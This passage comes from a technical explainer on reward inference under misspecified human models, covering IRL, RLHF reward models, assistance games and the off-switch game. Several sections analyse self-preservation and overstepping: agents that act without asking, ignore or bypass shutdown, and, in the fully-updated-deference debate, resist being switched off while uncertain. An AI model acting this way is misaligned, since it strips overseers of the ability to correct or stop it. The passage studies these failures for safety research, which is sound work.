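Over all choices, the person takes the faster option 18% of the time. A hypothesis with a reward that depends only on speed has to predict the same percentage for both kinds of choice, so the one closest to the person's behavior in KL divergence predicts 18%. Its speed weight is $\ln(0.18/0.82)$, or about −1.5, so the agent concludes that the person dislikes speed.

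More data strengthen this conclusion. After 100 choices, the typical odds for a weight of −1.5 over a weight of 0 are about four billion to 1. After 1,000 choices, the 95% credible interval runs from about −1.7 to −1.35. Its width is right for the value it estimates, as the sandwich interval's was for the sensor with stray readings.

In situations like those it observed, the agent does fairly well. It always picks the slower option, which is right for 90% of the choices, and the person loses 1 in each of the rest. It can do much worse when the situation changes. Given ten equally safe routes with speeds from 1 to 10, it picks the slowest, and the person loses 9. If the slower of two options is also less safe, the agent still picks it, and the person loses 4. The earlier bound on regret covers only situations like those in the data, so it doesn't limit these losses.

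An analyst who recorded safety could discover the fault by looking only at choices between equally safe options, where the person picks the faster one 73% of the time and the model predicts 18%. A check on the overall percentage would miss the fault. If the agent had never observed these choices, which make up 10% of the total, the closest weight would be −2. The model would then predict a 12% chance of the faster option every time, which matches the person's behavior exactly. The KL divergence would be zero, and no check on those data could reveal the error. Strictly speaking, the model would not be misspecified, because it would contain the distribution that generates the data, though not the person's reward function.

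Adding safety to the candidates would solve the first problem but not the second. If the data included the 10% of choices between equally safe options, the posterior would concentrate on the true weights. Without those choices, every pair of weights in which safety exceeds speed by 2 would fit equally well. More varied observations help an agent that has safety among its features, but for an agent that scores only speed, they only change which wrong weight is closest. The closest weight becomes positive only when more than 62% of the observed choices are between equally safe options.

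### What the person could choose and what the person knew

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies an agent that is wrong about which options a person chose from. In the paper's example, a shopper notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. The agent assumes that the shopper also considered the cheaper pack with more peanuts, so it infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

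Suppose one candidate reward function values the flashy pack at 1 and the plain pack at 0, and another reverses these values. If the shopper saw only the flashy pack, buying it had probability 1 under both candidates, so the purchase is no evidence for either. But an agent that wrongly assumes the shopper saw both packs, and uses $\beta=1$, multiplies the odds on the first candidate by about 2.7 with each purchase. If the odds start even, they are about 22,000 to 1 after ten such purchases.

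Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes through grids with lava, and varied both the options the person had and the options the agent assumed the person had. They measured regret relative to an agent that knew the real options, so negative regret means that the wrong assumption helped. The results below are from 24 cases of each kind.

| Options the agent assumes | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean regret |
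|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of the person's and more | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly different | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of the person's and more | No | 0.23 |
| Partly different | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors did not change the agent's behaviour. The first two rows cancel exactly, because swapping the two sets of options turns one case into the other and reverses the sign of the regret. The last row includes a case with a regret of 24.7. In that row, the person's choice can be the worst of the options the agent considers. In one such case, a person had only two routes, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. The agent compared that route with others that were all shorter and had less lava, so it concluded that the person wanted long routes and lava.

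Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many options, which makes the worst case less likely. The peanut example shows that this can also do harm, though less on average. If the person chooses something outside the assumed set, the agent can tell that the set is wrong and fall back on a safe default.

An agent can also infer the wrong reward by misjudging what a person knows. Steinhardt and Evans, in a 2017 essay on misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning, describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An agent that assumes the person knew the opening hours would infer that they wanted to go for a walk. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may have a false belief about it, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects, and each explanation implies different preferences. The agent can't observe beliefs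 or rewards directly.

### Biased choices and long plans

Steinhardt and Evans also give an example of procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and waits until the last day. Doing the work has a utility of −1 for her, and an agent tries to infer how much she values having it done. A perfectly rational person would do the task at once or never, so an agent that assumes rationality with some random noise is very confident after six days that she values having it done at less than 1. When she finally does it, the agent attributes all her behaviour to noise, and its estimate returns roughly to where it started. A second agent, which allows that Alice may give extra weight to the present, never becomes confident that she doesn't care about the task.

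Long plans cause a further problem because a very wrong reward function can predict behaviour nearly as well as the right one. If someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100, the hypothesis that the person enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A hypothesis with the right goal but small errors about the steps towards it could easily do worse. Steinhardt and Evans accept that it is reasonable to object that the details of the person's work would show that it serves a goal, so a hypothesis with the right goal would predict those details better. But they point to language modelling, where programs that treated text as a plain sequence long predicted the next word better than programs built on grammatical structure.

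Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much a wrong model of the human harms reward inference. They simulated the people because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to score the agent's answer. Starting from an ideal planner, they changed one part at a time to produce optimism, short-sightedness, loss aversion and other biases. The agent updated on the simulated behaviour in 20 small random environments, each with 64 candidate reward functions, and they recorded its log score for the true one.

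An agent that assumed Boltzmann rationality when the person had a different bias often did worse than one that kept its prior. A uniform prior over 64 candidates gives a log score of 4.16, and an agent does worse only by becoming confident in false candidates. The true reward function was always among the candidates in these experiments, so the wrong model of the person alone caused the poor scores.

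A roughly correct model of the human was often good enough. In many cases, an agent that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. This was also true when the agent confused two kinds of short-sightedness, planning only a few steps ahead and discounting the future heavily.

Biased people can also be more informative than rational ones if the agent models them correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the agent learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead behaved in two distinct ways, so the agent could rule out about half the candidates. Chan and colleagues note that the agent needs a precise model of the bias to use this extra information, and that they still have to test the findings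 in more realistic settings.

People's behaviour can also change while the agent watches. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier models of human error assumed a fixed way of acting, and studies how to infer preferences from a person who is still learning.

### Which errors in the human model are harmless

A simulation covers only the biases that its designers try. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) instead derive exactly which errors in the human model still let the agent learn an acceptable reward function. They assume that the agent has unlimited data, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that the human model can reproduce the observed behaviour. Under their weaker standard, a learned reward function is acceptable if it has the same optimal behaviour as the true one. Under the stronger,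 it must also rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order.

| Assumed human model | Same optimal behaviour if the person really | Same ranking of all behaviour if the person really |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | is Boltzmann-rational, with any $\beta$ |
| Always optimal | has no deviation at all | not guaranteed even without error |
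| Maximum causal entropy (reward plus a bonus for random behaviour) | has no simple description | differs only in the size of the bonus |

The difference between the two guarantees matters when the agent has to trade outcomes off against each other. Suppose three options are worth 10, 9 and 0 to a person, who picks them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, with probabilities that depend only on the options' rank. An agent that assumes $\beta=1$ infers values of 1.79, 1.10 and 0. It identifies the best option correctly, but it values a 70% chance of the best option and a 30% chance of the worst at 1.25, so it prefers that gamble to getting the middle option for certain, which it values at 1.10. The person values the gamble at 7 and the middle option at 9.

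A wrong $\beta$ is harmless because it only rescales the rewards. If the person's true $\beta$ is 2 and the agent assumes 1, the agent learns rewards twice as large, which does not change any ranking. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this fact and extends it to a person who is slightly mistaken about the task. If some nearby candidate reward function explains the person's behaviour in every environment, the learned reward transfers to new environments about as well as the person's own behaviour does.

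### How large an error a small one can cause

Models of human behavior are never exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly right model gives a nearly right reward function. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one result in each direction. They measure the error in the human model by KL divergence and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters. The agent infers the parameters by maximum likelihood.

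The negative result concerns continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed human model, there is a true way of behaving that is arbitrarily close to the assumed one in KL divergence and still leads to a huge error. The squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidates, so it has no limit if the candidates can be arbitrarily far apart. The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the actions in the data, using tall peaks in the probability density that are so narrow they contain almost no probability. These peaks hardly affect the KL divergence, but the likelihood depends only on the density at the recorded actions. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since the peaks must sit exactly where the data fell.

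The positive result assumes that the log-probability of each action, as a function of the reward parameters $\theta$, curves downwards everywhere by at least some constant $c$. This property, *strong log-concavity*, must hold for both the true behaviour $\pi^*$ and the assumed model $\tilde\pi$. Then, if $\tilde\theta$ are the inferred parameters and $\theta^*$ the true ones,

$$E\big[\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;E_s\Big[D\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big],$$

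where the right-hand average is over the situations $s$ that the person encounters. Halving the divergence halves the bound. For a Boltzmann choice between two options one unit apart, $c$ is about 0.1 if the weight lies between −2 and 2. A divergence of 0.01 then limits the expected squared error to about 0.2, provided that the true behaviour satisfies the assumption with the same constant. The constant shrinks towards zero when choices become nearly certain, because someone who always takes the same option reveals little about how much they prefer it.

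The bound does not help the agent that scores only speed, because the error in its model of the person is not small. Even with the correct speed weight of 1, the model has a KL divergence of about 0.75 per choice from the real behaviour. The bound's assumption can also fail in simple navigation problems. Still, small errors in the human model did not produce large reward errors in Hong and colleagues' experiments. These used simulated biases in grid worlds and a lunar landing game, and a bias derived from real people's demonstrations.

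Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that distance between parameters is the wrong measure. Multiplying a reward function by 1,000 moves it far away but doesn't change how it ranks behaviour, while a tiny reward function and its negative are close together but rank behaviour in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best, when several usually fit equally well, and that it is unclear when strong log-concavity holds. Their own measure runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only when two reward functions rank all behaviour in the same order.

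If a human model varies continuously with the reward, as the Boltzmann model does, a small error in behaviour does not guarantee a small error in the reward by this measure. Someone who very slightly prefers A to B might pick A 50.1% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference 49.9%. Their behaviour is almost identical, but their reward functions are opposites, so the distance between them is 1. That distance overstates the harm in this case, because the measure ignores scale and a person who barely prefers A loses little if the inferred preference is reversed.

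The results about the discount factor and the environment are harder to dismiss. Suppose the person discounts future rewards by 0.98 per step and the agent assumes 0.99. For any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, adding

$$0.99\,\Phi(\text{next state})-\Phi(\text{current state})$$

to the reward changes nothing for someone who discounts by 0.99, because over a whole path the terms cancel except for a constant. The agent's data therefore cannot rule out such an addition. At the person's real rate the terms don't cancel. If $\Phi$ is 1,000 in one state and 0 elsewhere, the addition acts like a bonus of 10 for each visit to that state. Since $\Phi$ can be as large as one likes, even the smallest error in the discount factor removes any guarantee that the distance is below 0.5. The same is true of the smallest error about how actions change the environment.

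These worst cases show that the standard human models come with no guarantee, but they don't show that an agent would usually learn something absurd. Skalse and Abate note that a narrower set of candidate reward functions could exclude the harmful additions, but the designers would then have to be sure that the set still contained the true one.

### Reward models for chatbots

None of this depends on the agent being Bayesian. Developers train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude partly by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a neural network called a reward model learns to score responses from these comparisons, and the developers then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. The standard reward model assumes that a person prefers response $a$ to response $b$ with probability

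$$\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)=\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}},$$

which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. It is the Boltzmann formula with two options and $\beta=1$. Developers choose the scores $r$ that make the recorded comparisons most probable.

Let $p(a,b)$ be the true share of comparisons in which people prefer $a$. With unlimited data, the quantity that the developers minimize is the average log score, and by the identity in the first section it equals

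$$\text{constant}+\text{average over pairs of }D\big(p(a,b)\,\|\,\sigma(r(a)-r(b))\big).$$

The fitted reward model is therefore the KL-closest hypothesis. It is a single estimate rather than a posterior, but it has the same faults if people choose for reasons the scores cannot express. Fitted to the speed example, it also gives a weight of −1.5.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, define *hidden context* as anything that affects the comparisons but is not an input to the reward model, such as who made them or what instructions that person had. They prove that when there is hidden context, the fitted scores rank responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule that in their version ranks each option by its average chance of winning a comparison with the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs,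 a reward model flexible enough to give any score to any response, and a small penalty on large scores.

The main step is short. At the minimum, the slope of the loss with respect to $r(a)$ is zero, which gives

$$\sum_{b\ne a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)+\kappa\,r(a)=\sum_{b\ne a}p(a,b),$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant that comes from the penalty. The right-hand side is the Borda count up to scale. If we add one half to both sides, for a comparison of $a$ with itself, the left-hand side becomes the same increasing function of $r(a)$ for every response. A response with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score.

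*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people prefer red to green and green to blue, and three prefer blue to red and red to green. Red wins 7 of the individual comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so the reward model ranks red first, although three of the five people like blue best. The model's fitted scores predict that 58% of people would choose red over blue, but only 40% would.

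Borda count also differs from average benefit. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, high-income students who use a college-admissions chatbot would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are high-income, and the information has a benefit of −1 for each of them and 10 for each of the others. Including it has an average benefit of 1.2, but 80% of comparisons favor leaving it out, so its fitted score is 1.39 lower and the chatbot learns to omit it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because a comparison records which option a person prefers but not by how much. The fitted ranking does match the average benefit if the hidden context only adds random noise of the same kind to every response. Giving less weight to strong preferences can help when a small group has dangerous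 ones.

Their remedy is to estimate a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. They tested it on a public data set in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They counted how often a reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one, on prompts designed to make a chatbot break its rules. The standard model did so on 25% of the prompts. One version of the new model did so on 32% when they scored each response by the average of its distribution, but on only 13% when they used a very low value in the distribution. Its accuracy on ordinary questions was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. They did not train a chatbot on the new scores.

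### Findings from 2025 and 2026

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that the theorem's Borda count result describes a limiting case. Real reward models learn from few comparisons and have to generalize across prompts, which obscures the voting rule. The trained chatbot's behavior also depends on which responses it was likely to give before training. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) adds a failure case in which the strategy with the highest total benefit is never the best on any single question. Borda count ranks that strategy second, with 3 points against 4.

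The formula excludes cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Cycles arise when different qualities decide different comparisons. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists cycles among the formula's failures and reports a result by Qin and colleagues that finite data from pairwise comparisons cannot identify the different types of rater behind them. Identifying the types would require raters to rank three or more responses at a time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes more flexible models that give raters different values of $\beta$ or build a separate reward model for each person or group. Fitting these models requires knowing who made each comparison, or at least something about the rater.

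Training a chatbot on a wrong reward model makes the error larger. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the learned reward into a true part and a spurious part. Training multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly training follows the reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose that $\lambda=1$ and that 49.5% of a chatbot's responses are acceptable and have a learned reward of 0.5, another 49.5% are unacceptable and have a reward of 0, and the last 1% are unacceptable but have a feature that earns them a reward of 5. The reward model looks good because it ranks the acceptable response higher in 98% of comparisons between an acceptable and an unacceptable one. After training, the rare responses make up 53% of the output, and the share of acceptable responses drops from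 49.5% to 29%.

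## Deference to humans when the reward hypotheses are wrong

An agent with a wrong reward function does less harm if people can stop it. A person who sees the agent choose the slowest of ten equally safe routes could order it to stop, and the agent could treat the order as evidence that its estimate of the reward is wrong. Stuart Russell and colleagues at Berkeley argue that an agent that is uncertain about what people want has its own reason to obey. The argument depends on how uncertain the agent is, and a misspecified model can make the agent certain of a wrong reward function.

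### Assistance games

The formal setting is a game between a person and a robot, defined in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) and called an *assistance game* in later papers. The reward function has a parameter $\theta$, drawn from a prior that both players know, but only the person sees $\theta$. At each step, both players observe the state of the world, choose actions and receive the same reward. Each then sees the other's action.

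If the person wants coffee, the robot gains when the person gets coffee, but it doesn't come to want coffee itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best joint strategy depends only on the current state and the robot's posterior over $\theta$. An error in that posterior therefore directly affects the robot's actions.

A person who shares a reward with a robot also has a reason to teach it. In one of their examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.53 to the person and a staple 0.47, and the robot starts with a uniform prior on these values. Two paperclips are worth 1.06, and one of each is worth 1. But if the robot sees two paperclips, it infers a strong preference and makes 90 more, worth 47.7. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. A person who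 knows this will make one of each, so a robot that assumes people act as if nobody were watching has the wrong human model.

### The off-switch theorem

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this framework to a single decision. The robot has a plan that is worth $U$ to the person, but it doesn't know $U$. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing its off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the plan and wait for the person to let it proceed or switch it off.

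A rational person lets the plan proceed only if $U$ is not negative. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is then

$$\Delta=\min\Big\{P(U>0)\,E[U\mid U>0],\;\;P(U<0)\,E[-U\mid U<0]\Big\}.$$

The first term is the gain over switching off, and the second is the gain over acting at once. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse. It is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad. The result rests on these premises:

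- *The robot's payoff is the person's payoff.* It gains nothing from staying switched on for its own sake.
- *The robot is uncertain.* If it is sure that the plan is good, $\Delta$ is zero and it is indifferent between waiting and acting.
- *The person knows whether the plan is good and decides accordingly.* If the person pressed the switch at random, waiting would never beat the best of the other options.
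- *Asking is free.*
- *The robot cannot learn about $U$ in any other way.*

### How certainty removes the reason to ask

If a plan is worth either +1 or −1, and the robot gives probability $q$ to +1, then acting at once has an expected value of $2q-1$, and letting a rational person decide has an expected value of $q$.

| Probability that the plan is good | Acting at once | Letting the person decide | Gain |
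|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

If asking carries a penalty of 0.01 for the person's time, the robot stops asking once it is more than 99% sure. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 that the main off-switch results hold only when human feedback carries no such penalty.

Human error has a similar effect. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, letting them decide is worth $q-e$, which is better than acting without asking only if $e$ is below $1-q$. The robot therefore asks only when it thinks the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. If it is 60% confident that its action is right, it asks when the person's error rate is below 40%. If it is 99.9% confident, the error rate must be below 0.1%.

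Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives an example with a wider range of payoffs. An assistant called Rob may book a hotel for Alice, and he believes its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5. If Alice's answer misrepresents her preference with probability $\epsilon$, asking is worth $40.5-41\epsilon$, so Rob books without asking once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 1.2%. He would still be willing to listen to her, since information does him no harm, but he would book whatever she said. Neth points out that this is reasonable if Rob's prior is reasonable and can look very bad if it isn't. The off-switch argument was supposed to work without designers having to specify people's preferences correctly, but it requires them to get the prior right.

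Designers could make the robot less certain about $U$ so that it defers more. Suppose its belief about $U$ is normal with mean 1, and the person decides by the Boltzmann formula with $\beta=1$. If the belief has a standard deviation of 2, waiting for the person's decision yields about 0.21 more than acting, on average, but with a standard deviation of 0.5 it yields about 0.23 less. However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of options available to it.

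A misspecified model has the opposite effect and can lead the agent to act without asking. The agent in the previous section scored only speed and settled on a speed weight of −1.5, although the person's real weight was 1. Suppose it now plans to take the slower of two equally safe routes. It values the plan at +1.5 and expects the person to stop it by mistake 18% of the time, so it calculates that asking would lower the expected value by 0.27. But the plan is worth −1 to the person, and asking would prevent most of that loss.

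If the person orders the agent to stop, the agent treats the order as weak evidence. One order shifts the odds towards the true weight by a factor of about 4. After 100 observed choices, the typical odds against the true weight are about $5\times10^{28}$ to 1, so the person would have to order the agent to stop about 47 times in a row to bring the odds back to even.

### A sign error

A programming mistake can have the same effect without any learning. In Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), the person's parameter $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth $2-52\theta$, which is 2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. The person recommends an action, then the AI system updates on the recommendation and chooses. There is a 10% chance that a sign error in its reward function makes it value the risky action at $2+52\theta$.

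A faulty system takes the risky action whatever the person recommends, because it expects either 2 or 54, both more than 1. In 5% of cases the system is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, so the person loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. Even with the best possible outcomes in the other 95% of cases, the total is −1.05, so the game has a negative expected value whatever the person does.

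Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the system decides for itself whether to obey, because a faulty system values shutting down at 0 and continuing at 2 or 54. If the designers instead hard-code obedience to the command, the person can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the system takes the risky one. The outcome is then worth 1 in the 90% of cases where the system works and 0 in the rest, for an expected value of 0.9. Most of Carey's other variants, in which the system could avoid the shutdown button or received a reward for shutting down, also failed.

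The off-switch theorem doesn't protect the person here because the faulty system assigns zero probability to the true reward function. It is uncertain about $\theta$, but every value it considers makes the risky action look better. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify, and should work even if the prior or the reward function is wrong. The 0.9 depends on the hard-coded part being free of errors, which is easier to check for one command than for a whole model of human preferences.

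### Missing features and a test for them

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order in each round, infers the person's reward weights from all the orders so far, and then either obeys or does what it considers better. If its model is right, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys, because it can correct the person's mistakes. In the long run it obeys only the orders that are best for the person.

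Milli and colleagues then simulated robots with the wrong set of features. A robot that lacked some of the features the person cared about was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than one with exactly the right features, and still did better than one that always obeyed.

The robot can follow an order only if some set of weights would make that order the best choice. For example, if a robot scores three routes only by their speeds of 1, 2 and 3, a positive weight favours the fastest route and a negative weight favours the slowest, so no weight favours the middle one. If the person orders the middle route because it is safest, the robot will not take it. With more features, more orders can be the best choice under some set of weights. However, the simulated robots with surplus features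 also had all the true ones. Adding scenery and fuel cost would help the speed robot only to the extent that they correlated with safety.

The same fact gives a test for missing features:

1. Obey every order for the first ten rounds.
2. For each of these orders, estimate the weights from that order alone, by maximum likelihood.
3. Check whether the ordered action is the best one under that estimate.
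4. If this holds for nearly all the orders, start acting on the weights inferred from all of them. Otherwise, keep obeying.

The test works because a robot that uses maximum likelihood will follow a single order whenever any weights could justify it, so repeated failures to do so suggest that a feature is missing. In the simulations, running the test improved the robot's performance when features were missing and didn't change it when none were.

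The test can detect more when the person has more options. If the person picks the safest of ten routes and safety is unrelated to speed, the ordered route is neither the fastest nor the slowest in 80% of cases, and the speed robot fails the test immediately. With only two routes, the ordered route is always either the fastest or the slowest, so some weight on speed explains any order and the robot always passes. The test would therefore miss the fault in the previous section's two-option example, where the learned weight has the wrong sign.

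Carey describes another fault that such tests miss. Suppose the robot's model treats a good action and a bad action as the same. The person always orders the good one, and the robot predicts every order perfectly. Once it acts for itself, it performs the bad one every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot would pass the test and then permanently ignore the instruction to shut down.

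### Fully updated deference

The off-switch game also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. This possibility is central to an objection by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known as the problem of *fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection and includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell.

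Suppose the agent has two equally likely theories about what people want, and a plan that is ideal under one is worthless under the other. Guessing would achieve half of the possible value on average. If the agent expects people to achieve more than half by themselves after switching it off, it prefers being switched off to guessing. But it expects to achieve all of the possible value if it stays on, finds out which theory is true, and then carries out the ideal plan. An agent that can foresee this will resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

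How bad that is depends on the theories. In the essay's example, the agent is sure that people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. It has a reason to ask about colour, but once it knows the answer, nothing people say will change its mind. As in Carey's example, the agent was uncertain about the wrong question.

One reply is that the objection raises no problem beyond misspecification. If the true reward function is among the agent's hypotheses and its probabilities are accurate, then an agent that resists shutdown because it expects to serve people better is usually right, and people gain from its resistance. Russell makes a similar point in the exchange, arguing that an agent could become certain of a terrible reward function only if its prior gave zero probability to everything better, and that designers should not use such a prior. Until the agent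 has learned enough, it will act cautiously and ask permission. He adds that if the prior omits the true function but includes one close enough that pursuing it gives people 99.9% of the attainable value, they are still probably far better off than they would be on their own.

Yudkowsky answers that the agent stops deferring once it has more to lose than to gain from further observation, even if it is still uncertain. He expects that under any learning rule people now know how to write down, the agent's average estimate at that point would be far from what people value. He thinks even a perfect rule would produce an agent that does the right thing but that people could not correct. If the programmers had made a mistake in the rule, the agent would not let them fix it.

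The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether anyone can write a prior and a human model that lead to the right reward function once all the evidence is in. Astral Codex Ten reaches nearly the same conclusion, that the disagreement depends on whether the agent can end up with a wrong model of human wants that nobody can correct. Researchers who doubt that the prior can be right want obedience as a safeguard in case it is wrong, and uncertainty inside a wrong model does not provide that safeguard. Someone more hopeful could still value the uncertainty while agents have much left to learn, and expect the study of human decisions to improve in the meantime.

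The results on misspecified updating weaken part of Russell's reply. An agent doesn't need a peculiar prior to become nearly certain of a wrong hypothesis, and this usually happens when its model omits the truth. It can also happen when the true reward function is among the candidates but the human model is wrong, as in the earlier simulations of biased people. Russell's figure of 99.9% also describes the outcome, and a small error in the reward function does not guarantee that outcome, especially when the agent searches many plans.

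### Private information and newer work

Sometimes an agent should act without asking even though its model is right. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an assistant has code for deleting files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

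| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant runs the older code without asking and waits with the newer code, the average is 1.75. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the person more information can make the best assistant defer less often. So an assistant that doesn't wait may have useful private knowledge, or it may be wrongly confident.

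Other recent work keeps the reward uncertainty but changes other parts of the game. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person sends the robot information about their preferences, and the robot uses it to estimate how much they value each outcome. If the person is boundedly rational, a robot with no uncertainty will disable its switch. The analysis assumes that both players know the prior, and leaves open how much the result depends on it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of the assistance game in which the robot can also block or cause its own shutdown.

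Until recently, assistance games were mostly too hard to compute except for small problems. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trains an assistant to help someone build a structure in the video game Minecraft without being told what the structure is. A neural network predicts the rewards and the person's next actions, which the assistant uses to plan. The assistant's ratings were nearly as high as an expert human helper's. The method needs a model of how people respond to the assistant, so errors in that model remain a risk.

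*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning algorithms with a proven guarantee for repeated games of this kind. The person's preferences can change from round to round, as long as the changes don't respond to what the players do. Over $T$ rounds, the algorithms guarantee the players about 63% of the total reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly like $T^{3/4}$. Halving the average shortfall per round therefore takes about 16 times as many rounds. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

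The assistant in this work has no prior over reward functions, so it has no reward hypotheses that could be wrong. It doesn't need them because it observes the reward that each pair of actions produced and the person follows a matching algorithm. An agent that has to infer what people want from their behaviour doesn't observe that reward.

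## Decision rules that allow for missing hypotheses

The assistant in that last work avoids wrong reward hypotheses by not using any. An agent that needs hypotheses can allow for the true one being missing by using a much larger model, measuring how badly its whole model fits, or choosing actions that would do tolerably well even if every hypothesis were somewhat wrong.

### Every computable hypothesis

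In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every hypothesis a computer program can calculate. A hypothesis whose shortest program is $k$ bits long gets a prior probability of about $2^{-k}$. Suppose a 100-bit program generates the alternating coin of the first section. The Bayesian forecast is a weighted average that gives this program a weight of about $2^{-100}$, so its total log score exceeds the program's by at most about $100\ln 2\approx 69$, however long the sequence runs. An agent that considers only independent tosses adds about that much to its log score every 100 tosses.

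Some of this protection remains even when no program generates the data. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 that if every second bit of a sequence is 1 and the rest are arbitrary, the normalized forecasts for those second bits approach certainty. They left open whether the forecasts also converge when those bits are 1 with some fixed probability, such as 90%.

No program can compute these forecasts exactly. The problem is worse for AIXI, an idealized agent that uses a universal prior to plan its actions. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), AIXI is not even *limit computable*, meaning that no program can revise its guesses at AIXI's choices and always eventually settle on the correct ones.

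### Agents that are part of the world they model

A prior has a *grain of truth* if it gives the true process a positive probability. This is hard when the world contains other agents of the same kind. Suppose an agent weighs 1,000 hypotheses that each take 1,000 steps to compute, so one update takes about a million steps. If its neighbour runs the same procedure, no hypothesis has enough steps to reproduce the neighbour's behaviour, unless there is a shortcut. Adding larger hypotheses doesn't help, because the agent and its neighbour then need more steps too. A universal prior also leaves out the other agents, because its hypotheses are all computable and agents that use such a prior are not.

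In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), the problem for games is whether there is a set of strategies, with a prior over them, that contains the best strategy for a Bayesian player with that prior. Self-prediction seems to rule this out, because a program could obtain a forecast of its own output and then do the opposite.

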